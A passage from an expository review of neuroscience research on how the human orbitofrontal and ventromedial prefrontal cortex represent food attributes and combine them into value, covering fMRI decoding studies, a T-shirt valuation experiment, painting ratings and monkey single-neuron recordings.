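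The medial spot met the condition for all four nutrients, with *p* values from below 0.001 for protein to 0.048 for fat. The lateral spot met it for carbohydrate and vitamins (both *p* = 0.045) but not for fat or protein. Neither spot showed increased coupling for all four nutrients when participants were bidding or seeing their bids confirmed. The researchers conclude that the medial OFC is mainly responsible for combining the nutrient information, and suggest that the value signal in the lateral OFC may be a copy sent back from the medial OFC.

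The data do not fully support that conclusion. The tests were one-sided, and a two-sided test would have put the p-value for fat at the medial spot above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two candidates were not tested against each other. Motoki and Suzuki warn that the method also cannot show which way information flows, and coupling would increase whether the medial OFC multiplied the attributes or only received them. Suzuki and colleagues leave open whether value depends on non-linear combinations of nutrients, and they note that past experience with a food probably affects its value too.

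### Texture in the mouth

Pictures show how a food looks, and people have to infer its other attributes. *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* avoided this by pumping milkshakes into the mouths of 22 people in the scanner. The researchers varied the fat and sugar, and measured how slippery each milkshake was by sliding one pig's tongue over another with the milkshake in between. Fattier milkshakes produced less friction. Participants moved their tongues in a way they had practised, rated the milkshakes and bid for a glass of each.

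The researchers could decode friction and bids independently of each other from almost the same spot, well to the side of the midline, so that spot seems to carry both an attribute and the total value. The region of cortex that registers touch in the mouth carried information about the liquid's thickness, but the researchers detected none about its value.

The tasting study found no value signal in the vmPFC during tasting, whereas the task with pictures produced a medial one. A value signal appeared a few seconds later, just before the bids, and it peaked slightly above the vmPFC and extended into it. Perhaps the midline regions become involved when a person has to turn an experience into a number. The task with pictures could not have shown this, because participants knew from the start of each trial that they would bid.

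Friction has an advantage over nutrient ratings because a machine can measure it, but it is still hard to separate from other properties of the liquid. The researchers could no longer decode friction after removing everything it shared with viscosity (the liquid's resistance to flow), nor could they decode viscosity after removing everything it shared with friction. The seven milkshakes differed in too few ways for the decoder to distinguish the two.

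### How hunger changes the patterns

Yoshimoto, Okazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Coexistence of sensory qualities and value representations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, studied what happens to such patterns when a person's state changes but the food stays the same. They scanned 24 men before and after lunch on two days, while the men rated how appetising 128 pictured foods were. The experiment was originally a trial of the hormone oxytocin, which had no detectable effect.

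The researchers used representational similarity analysis rather than a classifier. They compared the similarity between activity patterns for the same food in different sessions with the similarity between patterns for different foods. In the primary visual cortex and the fusiform gyrus, a higher visual area, a food produced similar patterns whether the participant was hungry or full. In the lateral OFC, it did so only when both sessions were before lunch or both were after it.

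Lunch made all the foods less appetising, but this change in value doesn't explain the difference between same-state and different-state pairs, which remained when the researchers matched the pairs of foods for how far apart their ratings were (*p* = 0.015). Time can't explain it either, because two sessions in the same state were always at least a week apart, while some sessions in different states were on the same day. Patterns in both the medial and the lateral OFC reflected value itself, as in the experiment with nutrients.

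Yoshimoto and colleagues conclude that the lateral OFC represents how a food would taste right now, which they call its sensory quality. They inferred this from the pattern of results, since they never asked participants about sensory qualities. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the lateral OFC represents nutrients. A person presumably believes that salmon contains just as much protein after a meal as before it, so if the region represented that belief, its activity patterns for salmon before and after the meal should be somewhat similar. Yoshimoto and colleagues detected no such similarity. A direct test would be to train a nutrient classifier on data from hungry people and test it on data from the same people when they are full.

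### Codes for one particular food

In psychology, a reward's *identity* is which reward it is, as distinct from how much it is worth. *Wanting this, not that* (Charbonneau and Rich, 2026) gives the example of a child who has just passed a favourite burger restaurant. Dinner at home may be as filling and tasty, but the child now wants a burger. An *identity-specific* value code represents the value of burgers and the value of pasta with different patterns. A general code represents both in the same way, so a classifier trained to decode the value of burgers would also work for pasta.

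Howard, Kahnt and colleagues (2015) used odours to separate identity from value. For each person, they chose a sweet and a savoury food odour that were equally pleasant, then diluted both to make less pleasant versions. Participants learned which symbol predicted each of the four odours. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making*, a review from the same laboratory, reports that patterns in the lateral OFC, hippocampus and anterior cingulate cortex distinguished the two expected food odours. Patterns in the medial OFC reflected how pleasant the expected odour was, regardless of which odour it was.

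A later experiment, *Identity prediction errors in the human midbrain update reward-identity expectations*, compared expected outcomes of equal value. OFC patterns differed according to which outcome was expected, and value cannot explain that difference.

Decoding a food's identity is less specific than decoding its attributes. A region that distinguishes orange from popcorn may be responding to sweetness, saltiness, memories of the cinema or all of these together. The odour experiments support the nutrient result in lateral OFC by showing that this region represents more about a food than its value, but they do not show that the brain represents the food's attributes separately.

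### Which part of the orbitofrontal cortex

Value could be decoded from the lateral OFC in all of the experiments. The two experiments with food pictures also found value in the medial OFC, but the milkshake experiment did not find it there while the liquid was in the mouth. Reviews describe the results of McNamee and colleagues (2013) differently. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Expectation-Guided Decision-Making* cites the paper for value codes in the lateral OFC that depend on the category of goods, whereas Newton-Fenner and colleagues cite it for such codes in the medial OFC and vmPFC.

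The labels for brain regions are part of the problem, so the table below gives the coordinates, in millimetres, where decoding worked best. It includes *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain*, in which participants learned that one abstract picture led to another, and the researchers decoded which picture was coming next.

| Decoded | Position | Region, as the paper names it | Source |
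|---|---|---|---|
| Value | (12, 53, −8) | medial OFC | Suzuki and colleagues |
| Value | (−36, 26, −11) | lateral OFC | Suzuki and colleagues |
| Fat | (−21, 56, −8) | lateral OFC | Suzuki and colleagues |
| Carbohydrate | (−15, 14, −17) | lateral OFC | Suzuki and colleagues |
| Protein | (33, 38, −14) | lateral OFC | Suzuki and colleagues |
| Vitamins | (18, 17, −20) | lateral OFC | Suzuki and colleagues |
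| Friction | (36, 42, −16) | mid-to-lateral OFC | *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* |
| Value | (38, 40, −14) | mid-to-lateral OFC | *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* |
| Next picture | (34, 38, −16) | central OFC | *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain* |

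The decoding peaks for protein, friction, the value of a milkshake and the next picture all lie within about 6 millimetres of one another, in what three papers call the lateral, mid-to-lateral and central OFC. The nutrient and milkshake experiments used searchlights (small spheres of voxels decoded together) with a radius of 9 millimetres, so their peaks are indistinguishable. A patch of cortex on the right side, about 35 millimetres from the midline, apparently carries several quite different kinds of information.

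The carbohydrate and vitamin peaks, however, are only 15 and 18 millimetres from the midline, hardly further out than the "medial" value peak at 12. The main difference is that they are almost 4 centimetres further back. Rolls, who counts areas 11 and 13 as medial OFC, would probably classify both peaks as medial. The nutrient experiment may therefore have found a difference between the front and back of the OFC as much as one between its middle and sides.

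### Attributes outside the orbitofrontal cortex

Suzuki and colleagues also decoded value from all six of the other regions they tested, including the amygdala and the dlPFC. They decoded all four nutrients from the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and from the primary visual cortex.

The researchers treat the parietal result with caution because it did not survive a correction for testing six extra regions. The lateral OFC result would not have survived that correction either, since its weakest *p* value (0.015) was about the same as the parietal cortex's (0.014). They did not apply the correction to the lateral OFC because they had predicted that result in advance, which is a legitimate reason but doesn't make the signal any stronger. When they averaged accuracy over the four nutrients, the evidence for decoding was stronger in the parietal cortex (*t* = 7.0) and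 the primary visual cortex (*t* = 5.9) than in the lateral OFC (*t* = 4.7). The lateral OFC was distinctive because it carried nutrient information without detectable information about brightness or colour.

In *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026) studied food attributes when people are not making choices. Twenty-five women viewed 96 pictures of food, each with a small coloured cross on it, and pressed a button to report the colour of the cross. Afterwards they rated the foods for calories, healthiness and how appetising they were. The researchers then compared the difference in ratings between each pair of foods with the difference in brain patterns.

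Foods with similar ratings for calories or health produced similar patterns in the occipitotemporal cortex, the part of the visual system that recognises objects. The correlations were tiny, between 0.028 and 0.037, but consistent across participants. They remained after the researchers controlled for the pictures' colours, simple edges and the features detected by a neural network trained to recognise objects. These controls test for visual similarity far more strictly than the eight averages in the nutrient experiment. Similar ratings of how appetising the foods were did not correspond to similar patterns in this region.

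The researchers could not separate calories from health. Pairs of foods that differed in one nearly always differed in the other (the two sets of differences had a correlation of 0.87), and once the researchers controlled for health, this part of the cortex no longer showed a relation with calories. They describe what remains as a single dimension of food properties. Fat and vitamins were also correlated, though much less strongly, so the same doubt applies to the nutrient findings in the OFC.

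Marrazzo and colleagues found no relation between patterns in the OFC and any of the ratings. This is weak evidence that the OFC doesn't represent the rated attributes, because its patterns agreed so little between participants that even a perfect model would have fitted them poorly. The OFC did respond more strongly on average to high-calorie foods than to low-calorie ones. It may also represent attributes mainly when a person needs them, and the task, reporting the colour of a cross, didn't require participants to value the foods.

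The findings also differ for the primary visual cortex, where a 2017 study could decode nutrients but a 2026 study found that neither calorie nor health ratings matched the activity patterns. The two methods can give different results for the same region because a classifier can use any difference in activity between high-fat and low-fat foods, even one carried by a few voxels, while the similarity method compares the whole pattern.

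### Decodable information and information the brain uses

Decoding an attribute from a brain region's activity doesn't show that the region computes the attribute or that downstream regions use this information. The visual cortex is the clearest example. Oranges look different from salami, and a computer program could learn to estimate vitamin content from photographs alone, so any region that preserves enough of the picture contains information about vitamins.

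A decoder is also trained on the correct answers and can combine all the voxels in whatever way predicts best, whereas a neuron elsewhere in the brain receives input only through its existing connections. In the nutrient experiment, sugar could be decoded from the lateral OFC about as well as carbohydrate, although sugar did not improve the best prediction of the bids. Sugar's overlap with carbohydrate may explain both results, but the decoding result alone would have suggested that people considered sugar separately.

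To show that the brain uses the information, researchers need to link variation in the neural pattern to variation in behaviour. Suppose a participant who values protein sees the yogurt four times, and on one occasion her lateral OFC shows a more protein-like pattern than usual. If she relies on that pattern, she should tend to bid more than usual on that occasion. Suzuki and colleagues averaged the four bids, so their analysis cannot show whether this happens.

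The milkshake experiment made this kind of comparison between people. Twenty of the participants returned on another day and ate as much as they liked of three curries that differed in fat content. Those whose OFC patterns had carried more information about friction and viscosity ate more fat, and the regression, which also included body mass index, explained 46 per cent of the differences in fat intake. The same measures did not significantly predict how much people ate in total, though they came close (*p* = 0.086). The result is promising, but an estimate from 20 people is very uncertain. The same result would also arise if people who like fatty food pay more attention to how it feels in the mouth.

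*Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain* is a counterexample. The next picture could be decoded from the OFC, but participants for whom decoding was more accurate did not have significantly better knowledge of which picture followed which.

Witkowski, Henein and colleagues (2026) came closest to the yogurt test in *Identity-specific reward expectations in orbitofrontal cortex guide goal-directed choices*, though they studied the identity of rewards rather than their attributes. Thirty hungry people learned that each of four symbols predicted one of two equally pleasant food odours, such as orange and popcorn. The researchers recorded the brain activity pattern for each expected odour. On a later day, participants saw two symbols and then chose between two cartoon planets, each yielding one of the odours. When both symbols predicted the same odour,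 people tended to choose the planet that yielded it.

On other trials the symbols predicted different odours, and choices split almost evenly. On these trials, the pattern in the left lateral OFC before the planets appeared tended to resemble the pattern for the odour that the person went on to choose (*p* = 0.009). This held when the researchers compared only trials with different symbols (*p* = 0.018), which rules out a response to the symbols' appearance. The visual cortex also distinguished the expected odours, but not when the researchers applied the same control.

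The finding depended somewhat on how Witkowski and colleagues defined the region. When they defined it for each participant from the other participants' data, the two *p* values became 0.054 and 0.038. Attention could also explain the result, since a person who happened to look longer at the orange symbol might have a stronger orange pattern and be more inclined to choose orange, without the pattern causing the inclination.

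Studies of OFC damage provide causal evidence, but it is less specific. Healthy people and animals that have eaten their fill of one food will choose an option that leads to a different one. Yoshimoto and colleagues recount that patients and animals with OFC damage show no such preference, so the region is apparently needed to act on a food becoming less attractive. But a lesion removes attribute, identity and value signals together, so it cannot show which of them the choice depended on.

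## How human ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines attributes

Showing that the vmPFC combines attributes takes more specific evidence than showing that it represents both attributes and value, because the brain could compute value from attributes in another region.

Suppose a woman judges a T-shirt by what the word printed on it means and how the word looks, and the shirt's value to her is 0.6 × meaning + 0.2 × look. As with taste and health, the neural coefficients for meaning and look in a region that encodes this value should have the same three-to-one ratio as her choice weights, and the ratio should change if she starts to care more about look. If she can't read the word, the coefficient for meaning should drop to zero. If a researcher adds her overall value to the regression, meaning and look should explain no further variance in the region's activity, because they affect it only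 through value.

A correlation with value is much weaker evidence. A region that responds only to the word's meaning will also be more active for the shirts she wants, because she wants them mostly for what the word means. So researchers also look for regions that represent only one of the attributes and check whether these become more strongly coupled to the vmPFC while she values the shirt, much as the nutrient experiment did for the lateral and medial OFC.

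### Shirts with Korean words

Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2013), in *Stimulus Value Signals in Ventromedial PFC Reflect the Integration of Attribute Value*, ran this experiment with real T-shirts. On the first day, participants rated how much they liked the look of 90 Korean words in various colours and fonts. None of them knew Korean, so the meanings couldn't influence these ratings. They also rated the meanings of the English translations, which included "betrayal" and "shame" as well as "joy" and "peace". The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated (mean correlation 0.01), which avoids the problem of overlapping attributes in experiments with food.

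Over the next two days, participants learned the meanings of 30 of the words. They saw another 30 just as often but never learned their meanings. On the fourth day, 36 people were scanned while they rated how much they would like to own a T-shirt printed with each of the 60 words. The researchers later posted each person a shirt from a randomly chosen trial. The researchers had already excluded seven other people for inconsistent ratings, so the results describe people with fairly stable tastes.

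With both attributes rated on the same scale, the average weight was 0.66 for meaning and 0.17 for look. A term for the product of the two was not significant, so a weighted sum described the ratings adequately. The weight for look is probably an underestimate, because participants were less consistent when they rated look twice than when they rated meaning twice. Noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero.

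Activity in the vmPFC rose with a shirt's overall value whether or not people could read the word on it. The peaks for readable and unreadable words were about 18 millimetres apart, but the areas overlapped, and the value signal in the overlap was equally strong for both. Activity in the overlap rose with both meaning and look when people could read the word, but only with look when they couldn't. This was predicted, and differences between the pictures can't easily explain it, because the readable and unreadable words were equally familiar and came in the same mixture of colours and fonts.

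It is less certain whether the attributes have the same relative weights in the vmPFC as in people's behaviour. Lim and colleagues tested whether each attribute's coefficient in the vmPFC was above zero, but not whether the ratio of the two coefficients matched that of a person's behavioural weights. Their data would have allowed a fair comparison, since noise in the ratings of look should shrink the neural coefficient and the behavioural weight to about the same degree. The highest *t* values in the medial frontal area were 5.10 for meaning and 5.08 for look, although participants gave meaning about four times as much weight. These values leave the question open, because peaks are by definition the places where an effect came out strongest, and *t* values depend on noise as well as effect size.

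### Where the separate attributes came from

Lim and colleagues expected to find the value of the word's look in the fusiform gyrus, which responds to the visual form of words, and the value of its meaning in the left posterior superior temporal gyrus, a language area above and behind the ear. Activity in the right fusiform gyrus rose with how much people liked the look (*t* = 2.39) but not with how much they liked the meaning (*t* = 0.47). The difference was significant in a one-sided test (*t* = 1.92) but would not have been in a two-sided test at the usual threshold. The signal was also too weak to detect when people couldn't read the words and could judge only their look. The researchers suggest that people may have paid less attention to those shirts.

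The language area responded to meaning (*t* = 3.57) but not significantly to look (*t* = 0.90), and the difference between the two responses was not significant. The two *t* values have almost the same ratio as the weights of 0.66 and 0.17, so if both coefficients were measured about equally well, a region that carried the shirt's overall value would give roughly the same result. The fusiform result is better evidence for a separate attribute signal, because a region that carried only overall value would have responded more to meaning than to look.

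While people valued the shirts, the fusiform gyrus was coupled to the vmPFC whether or not they could read the words. The language area was coupled to the vmPFC only when they could read them (*t* = 2.15, against −0.63 when they couldn't). The analysis had removed the part of each signal that varied with the attribute ratings, so the coupling didn't arise merely because the regions responded to the same shirts.

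A more basic problem is that the scanner averages over many neurons. Suppose half the neurons in a voxel respond only to look and the other half only to meaning. No neuron combines the two, but the voxel's signal rises with both attributes because the same blood supply serves all the neurons. The sum would then be an artifact of the measurement. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude this possibility, and neither can any other experiment that relies on the average signal in a region.

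### Gains, losses and prices

Lim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same vmPFC result, in which Basten and colleagues (2010) had people evaluate things that brought both gains and losses. Amygdala activity followed the losses, ventral striatum activity followed the gains, and vmPFC activity followed the net value. That fits the idea of separate inputs and a common total, but a gain and a loss may just be different amounts of the same attribute, so Lim and colleagues chose two very different attributes, look and meaning.

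Kahnt and colleagues (2011) studied objects whose features predicted different rewards, so participants had to combine several predictions. Activity patterns in the vmPFC encoded the combined value, while those in the dlPFC encoded how much the predictions varied. An object with features worth 4 and 6 has the same average as one with features worth 1 and 9, but the second is harder to judge because its features predict such different rewards. The dlPFC may be responding to the difficulty of combining the attributes, rather than supplying one of them as the fusiform gyrus did with the shirts.

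Price is a useful test of integration because it should lower an option's total value. A snack is a good buy to the extent that a person's willingness to pay exceeds its price. Two purchasing experiments described by Motoki and Suzuki suggest that the brain subtracts price from willingness to pay, but they differ on whether the vmPFC represents the result. In the experiment by Hare and colleagues, vmPFC activity tracked willingness to pay and lateral OFC activity tracked the difference between that and the price. In the experiment by Knutson and colleagues, activity in the ventral striatum tracked willingness to pay, activity in the insula tracked price, and activity in the vmPFC tracked the difference.

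Price can also count in an item's favour. Motoki and Suzuki describe a wine tasting in which people found the same wine more pleasant when they believed it was expensive, and activity in the vmPFC changed accordingly. So a region that combines attributes can't always subtract price from an item's value. It has to when someone is buying, but a guest who has been told what the bottle cost may take the price as a sign of quality.

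### From brushwork to liking

The researchers chose the shirts' two attributes in advance, but a painting can have any number of attributes, and most people couldn't list the ones that matter to them. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) scanned six people for four days each while they rated 1,000 paintings on a scale from 0 to 3. The paintings included Impressionist, Cubist and abstract works, and none appeared twice, so participants could not reuse a value they had worked out earlier in the experiment.

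The researchers described each painting by its low-level and high-level features. A computer measured the low-level features, such as the average hue, brightness and contrast of the picture and its parts. Thirteen people with experience of art rated four high-level features: how abstract or concrete the painting was, how dynamic or still, how hot or cold, and whether its mood was positive or negative. A painting's mood is different from how much people like it. Iigaya and colleagues give the example of Munch's *The Scream*, which people can still like despite its negative mood.

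The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each participant. It predicted ratings of paintings left out of the fit better than chance for all six people. An artificial neural network trained to recognise objects, then adapted to predict ratings of art, did about as well. The researchers hadn't given the network the features, but they had previously found that they could decode them from its layers. Properties such as average hue were easier to decode from the early layers, while a painting's concreteness was easier to decode from the later ones.

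The brain scans showed a similar progression. Early visual areas mainly carried low-level features, and the share of high-level features rose towards the later visual areas that recognise objects. Activity in early visual areas also resembled the trained network's early layers, and activity in late areas resembled its late layers. These similarities were absent when the network was untrained. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different method, the progression was less clear in one of the six participants.

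The progression stopped beyond the visual system. The posterior parietal, lateral prefrontal and medial prefrontal cortices each represented low-level and high-level features to a similar degree. These regions represented liking more strongly than the visual areas did, and it was strongest in the medial prefrontal cortex, where it appeared in all six people.

| Region | What Iigaya and colleagues found there |
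|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | Mostly low-level features |
| Higher visual cortex | A growing share of high-level features |
| Posterior parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex | Both kinds of feature, and some liking |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Both kinds of feature, and the strongest signal of liking |

To find out which features might feed into liking, Iigaya and colleagues looked for voxels that encoded features and also became coupled to the medial prefrontal value region while a painting was on the screen. Most of the overlap was in the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex, and almost none was in the visual areas. The coupling looked quite different in the pauses between paintings. They conclude that the parietal and lateral prefrontal regions may assemble the features from which the medial region constructs value, but note that they can't determine the direction of influence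 from their analysis.

This differs from the shirt study, where a visual region was itself coupled to the vmPFC. Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Lim and colleagues averaged activity across one predicted region and 36 people, which is a good way to detect a weak effect, while Iigaya and colleagues counted individual voxels that passed a strict threshold. The first analysis could have detected a weak coupling with visual cortex that the second missed.

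The fusiform signal in the shirt experiment followed how much a person liked the look of a word, so some valuing had already taken place there. The painting experiment looked for features such as brightness, which don't depend on the viewer's taste. In the weighted-sum model, such a feature corresponds to an attribute alone, and a signal that reflects liking corresponds to an attribute multiplied by its weight. If visual areas carry only unweighted attributes, the brain has to apply the weights later, perhaps through the strength of the connections to the vmPFC. The shirt results suggest that it applies some of them earlier.

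Predictions of liking improved modestly when the researchers added products of pairs of features, such as concrete and dynamic, to the weighted sum. Products of high-level features also matched activity in several brain regions, and the network's features predicted brain activity better than either version of the weighted sum. The brain evidently represents more about a painting than the listed features, so they may not be the true attributes, though they are a workable description of what people respond to.

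### Timing

fMRI is too slow to show whether activity appears in the order that this account requires, with attributes before value. Harris, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Construction of Stimulus Values in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, used electroencephalography, which measures voltages on the scalp thousandths of a second apart. Their participants evaluated both appealing and unappealing foods. Activity related to value appeared first towards the back of the head, 150 to 250 milliseconds after the picture, and moved forward over two later periods, 400 to 550 and 700 to 800 milliseconds.

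The signals came in the right order, but the earliest ones already varied with value. Either the brain computes some value early, as it seemed to for the look of the words, or the early signals followed an attribute that made the foods more appealing. Scalp electrodes also locate activity poorly, and Harris and colleagues describe their attempt to trace the signals to particular brain areas as exploratory. Electrodes inside the brain avoid that problem, but the value signals recorded from epilepsy patients in the snack auction can't show how the brain combined attributes without separate measurements of those attributes.

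### Whether the signal follows the weights

If the vmPFC carries a weighted sum of attributes, changing the weight a person gives each attribute should change how the region responds to it. In *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (2018), Tusche and Hutcherson used instructions to change these weights. In one of their tasks, 49 people in the scanner accepted or rejected proposals that would pay different amounts to themselves and an anonymous partner. If a participant rejected a proposal, both the participant and the partner got $20.

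When people chose as they naturally would, the weight on their own payment was 0.0082 and the weight on their partner's was 0.0010, a ratio of about eight to one. When the researchers asked them to focus on their partner's feelings, the weight on their own payment fell to 0.0037 and the weight on their partner's rose to 0.0059, so the partner's payment now had the larger weight. The share of generous choices rose from 29 to 67 per cent.

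Tusche and Hutcherson trained decoders to predict each attribute from patterns of brain activity. They found one vmPFC area whose patterns carried information about the person's own payment, the partner's payment and the fairness of the split, and, in a second task, about the taste and healthiness of foods. This area was centred nearly 2 centimetres in front of the one that Lim and colleagues had found. The instructions did not detectably alter the attribute information there, although they did in other regions.

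This appears to contradict the prediction. If the vmPFC carried only a weighted sum, its patterns should have contained little information about the partner's payment when people hardly cared about it, and much more when they did. One explanation is that the vmPFC carries the individual attributes as well as their weighted sum. A decoder could then read the partner's payment from the attribute signals under any instructions, and changes in the weighted sum might be too small to detect.

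The measurements also have two limitations. Decoding accuracy measures how reliably an attribute can be read from a pattern of activity, not how steeply activity rises with that attribute, so higher accuracy could reflect a steeper rise or less noise. When the researchers searched for areas that carried every attribute, they averaged the results over the different instructions, so an attribute could count as present in an area because of its results under one instruction alone.

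Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the evidence. *Under construction*, a 2020 review of how the frontal lobe builds values, reports that instructions, such as to think about the taste or healthiness of food, do change which attributes correlate with vmPFC activity. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from research on self-control, where the best-known result is a stronger health signal in dieters who resist tempting foods. Tusche and Hutcherson cite several experiments that failed to find changes in the vmPFC. The prediction about changing weights has the most mixed support of those listed at the start of this section.

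### Value, goal fit or confidence

All of this assumes that the vmPFC signal reflects how much a person wants something. In most experiments, however, participants have to choose or rate highly the item they want most, so that item also best fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated how much people wanted an item from how well it fit the task by sometimes asking them to choose the worst item.

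Thirty people in a brain scanner each made 144 hypothetical choices from sets of four consumer products they had already rated. In half the choices they picked the product they liked most, and in the other half the one they liked least. If a set's ratings are 8, 5, 5 and 2, a person picking the worst takes the product rated 2, which is 4 points below the average of the others. Because lower ratings are better in this task, that product counts as 4 points better than the others. Activity in the vmPFC should be low if it reflects how much more she wants the chosen product than the rest, and high if it reflects how well the product fits the goal.

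Frömer and colleagues examined the vmPFC and ventral striatum together, using the area that Bartra and colleagues identified in a meta-analysis. Activity rose with how much better the chosen product fit the goal than the alternatives did (a coefficient of 0.22, *p* = 0.001), but was not related to how much more people liked it (−0.03, *p* = 0.66). The pattern was similar in the vmPFC alone. When the whole set was attractive, people were also faster to choose the best product but slower to choose the worst.

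Activity still tracked liking, as it also rose with the average rating of all four products (0.21, *p* = 0.002), whichever product people had to pick. Frömer and colleagues suggest that this reflects an automatic appraisal of the set that happens alongside the choice but isn't part of it. The average rating also predicted how much people said they liked the set.

This doesn't rule out that the vmPFC combines attributes, because someone who has to pick the worst shirt still needs to consider both meaning and look. She can compute the same weighted sum and then reverse its sign, so that her weights of 0.6 and 0.2 become −0.6 and −0.2. *Under construction* takes a similar view, that the vmPFC signal adapts to the value of options for the current goal. On this view, the region still combines attributes, but "how much she wants it" describes the result only when her task is to get what she wants.

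The signal may also include confidence. Lebreton and colleagues (2015) argued that when people rate something, the vmPFC reflects both the rating and how sure they are of it. People tend to be surest about things they love or hate and less sure about those in between, so a confidence signal is roughly U-shaped across ratings. This could explain part of the result for choosing the worst product. Frömer and colleagues point out that how much better the chosen product fits the goal than the alternatives do is a good stand-in for confidence, since people can easily be certain of their choice when one product is clearly the worst.

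Confidence alone can't explain the results for shirts. Participants' ratings of the words' meanings were spread fairly evenly around neutral, from an average of −0.86 for the negative words to 0.78 for the positive ones. A U-shaped response would fall over the first half of that range and rise over the second, giving a coefficient near zero, but the coefficient in the vmPFC was clearly positive. The unpleasant words were needed to rule out confidence, as they are for arousal. Kahnt, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain*, similarly note that experiments on decisions often confound value with *salience*, or how strongly something commands attention.

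Iigaya and colleagues made a similar check with the paintings. They added two rough measures of attention to the analysis, response times and each rating's distance from the average, and the liking signal in the medial prefrontal cortex remained in all six people. Because distance from the average rating is high at both ends of the scale, including it also removes much of what a U-shaped confidence signal would contribute. These checks show that value accounts for part of the signal, though confidence could account for another part.

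The table shows how the readings differ when someone considers one shirt at a time, first to find shirts to keep and then to find shirts to throw away.

| Reading of the vmPFC signal | Hated, neutral and loved shirt when choosing what to keep | The same shirts when choosing what to throw away |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective value | Low, medium, high | Low, medium, high |
| Fit with the goal | Low, medium, high | High, medium, low |
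| Confidence | High, low, high | High, low, high |

An experiment with both tasks and measured attributes could therefore separate these explanations. If the coefficients for meaning and look kept their signs when the task changed, the signal would reflect how much people wanted the shirt. If the signs reversed, it would reflect how well the shirt fit the goal of the task. If the signal also reflected confidence, the response to both hated and loved shirts would be higher in either task. To confirm the effect of confidence, the researchers would have to ask people how confident they were and compare responses to shirts with the same rating but different confidence.

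*The Role Of The Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex In Value-Based Decision-Making* (2019), a doctoral thesis, found that subjective value best explained vmPFC activity, with little support for an alternative account based on mental navigation. In that account, the vmPFC treats attributes like the coordinates of a map and uses a grid-like code to navigate it, as the brain does for physical space. Activity would then depend on a person's path through the map, but could still correlate with value.

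## What single neurons in monkeys encode

Lim and colleagues couldn't tell whether any one neuron in the vmPFC combined a shirt's look with its meaning, because a scanner pools the activity of many neurons. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* gives the number in a voxel as several thousand, while *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes averaging over tens of thousands. A microelectrode, a very fine wire lowered into the brain, detects the electrical pulses of individual neurons, so a researcher can count how often one neuron fires for each offer. Most such recordings during value-based choice come from monkeys.

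Averaging across the neurons in a voxel can produce exactly the signal expected from a weighted sum of attributes, even if no single neuron encodes total value. Suppose half the neurons fire 6 more spikes per second for each point a shirt scores on meaning, and the other half fire 2 more for each point it scores on look. The average neuron then fires 3 more spikes per second for each point of meaning and 1 more for each point of look. This is the same three-to-one ratio as in a person who gives meaning a weight of 0.6 and look a weight of 0.2.

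Researchers who record from single neurons can regress each neuron's firing rate on the attributes and test whether any one neuron responds to all of them, with response weights in the same ratio as the animal's choice weights.

### An exchange rate between juices

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded from 931 cells while monkeys chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. Monkeys can't bid or fill in ratings, so they inferred value from the choices. They offered a fixed amount of the preferred juice, A, against increasing amounts of juice B, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of trials on which the monkey chose B. The curve crosses 50 per cent at the exchange rate between the juices. In one session the rate was 4.1, meaning one unit of A was worth 4.1 units of B to that monkey.

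If value rises in proportion to amount, this one number puts every offer on the same scale. The table gives values in units of juice B.

| Offer | Value of A offered | Value of B offered | Usual choice | Value of the chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of A or 1 of B | 4.1 | 1 | A | 4.1 |
| 1 of A or 3 of B | 4.1 | 3 | A | 4.1 |
| 1 of A or 6 of B | 4.1 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2 of A or 6 of B | 8.2 | 6 | A | 8.2 |

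About 54 per cent of the cells responded to the task, and their responses fell into three types, which match columns of the table. *Offer value* cells followed the value of one juice, whether or not the monkey chose it. *Chosen value* cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. The third type, first called taste cells and later *chosen juice* cells, distinguished juice A from juice B regardless of amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, add that these three variables explained the population's activity better than many others, including the sum of the two values and the difference between them. The responses did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

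Only the chosen value cells clearly combined two attributes, juice type and amount. In the last two rows of the table, the monkey takes 6 units of B and then 2 units of A. A cell that encoded value rather than volume would fire more for the 2 units of A. An offer value cell for juice B only has to respond more when there is more of B, so it might encode volume instead.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) added a third juice to their earlier experiment. They found that a cell encoding the value of apple juice, for example, did so in the same way whether the alternative was grape juice or water. They called this menu invariance. If values don't depend on the alternatives, an animal that chooses by value can't have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

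Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe two studies in which cells adjusted their firing rates to the range of values on offer, so the same spread of rates covered small differences in value in one block of trials and large ones in another. Full adjustment seemed to take at least 10 to 20 trials. A downstream region would need information about the current range to recover the value from a given firing rate.

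### Varying a second attribute

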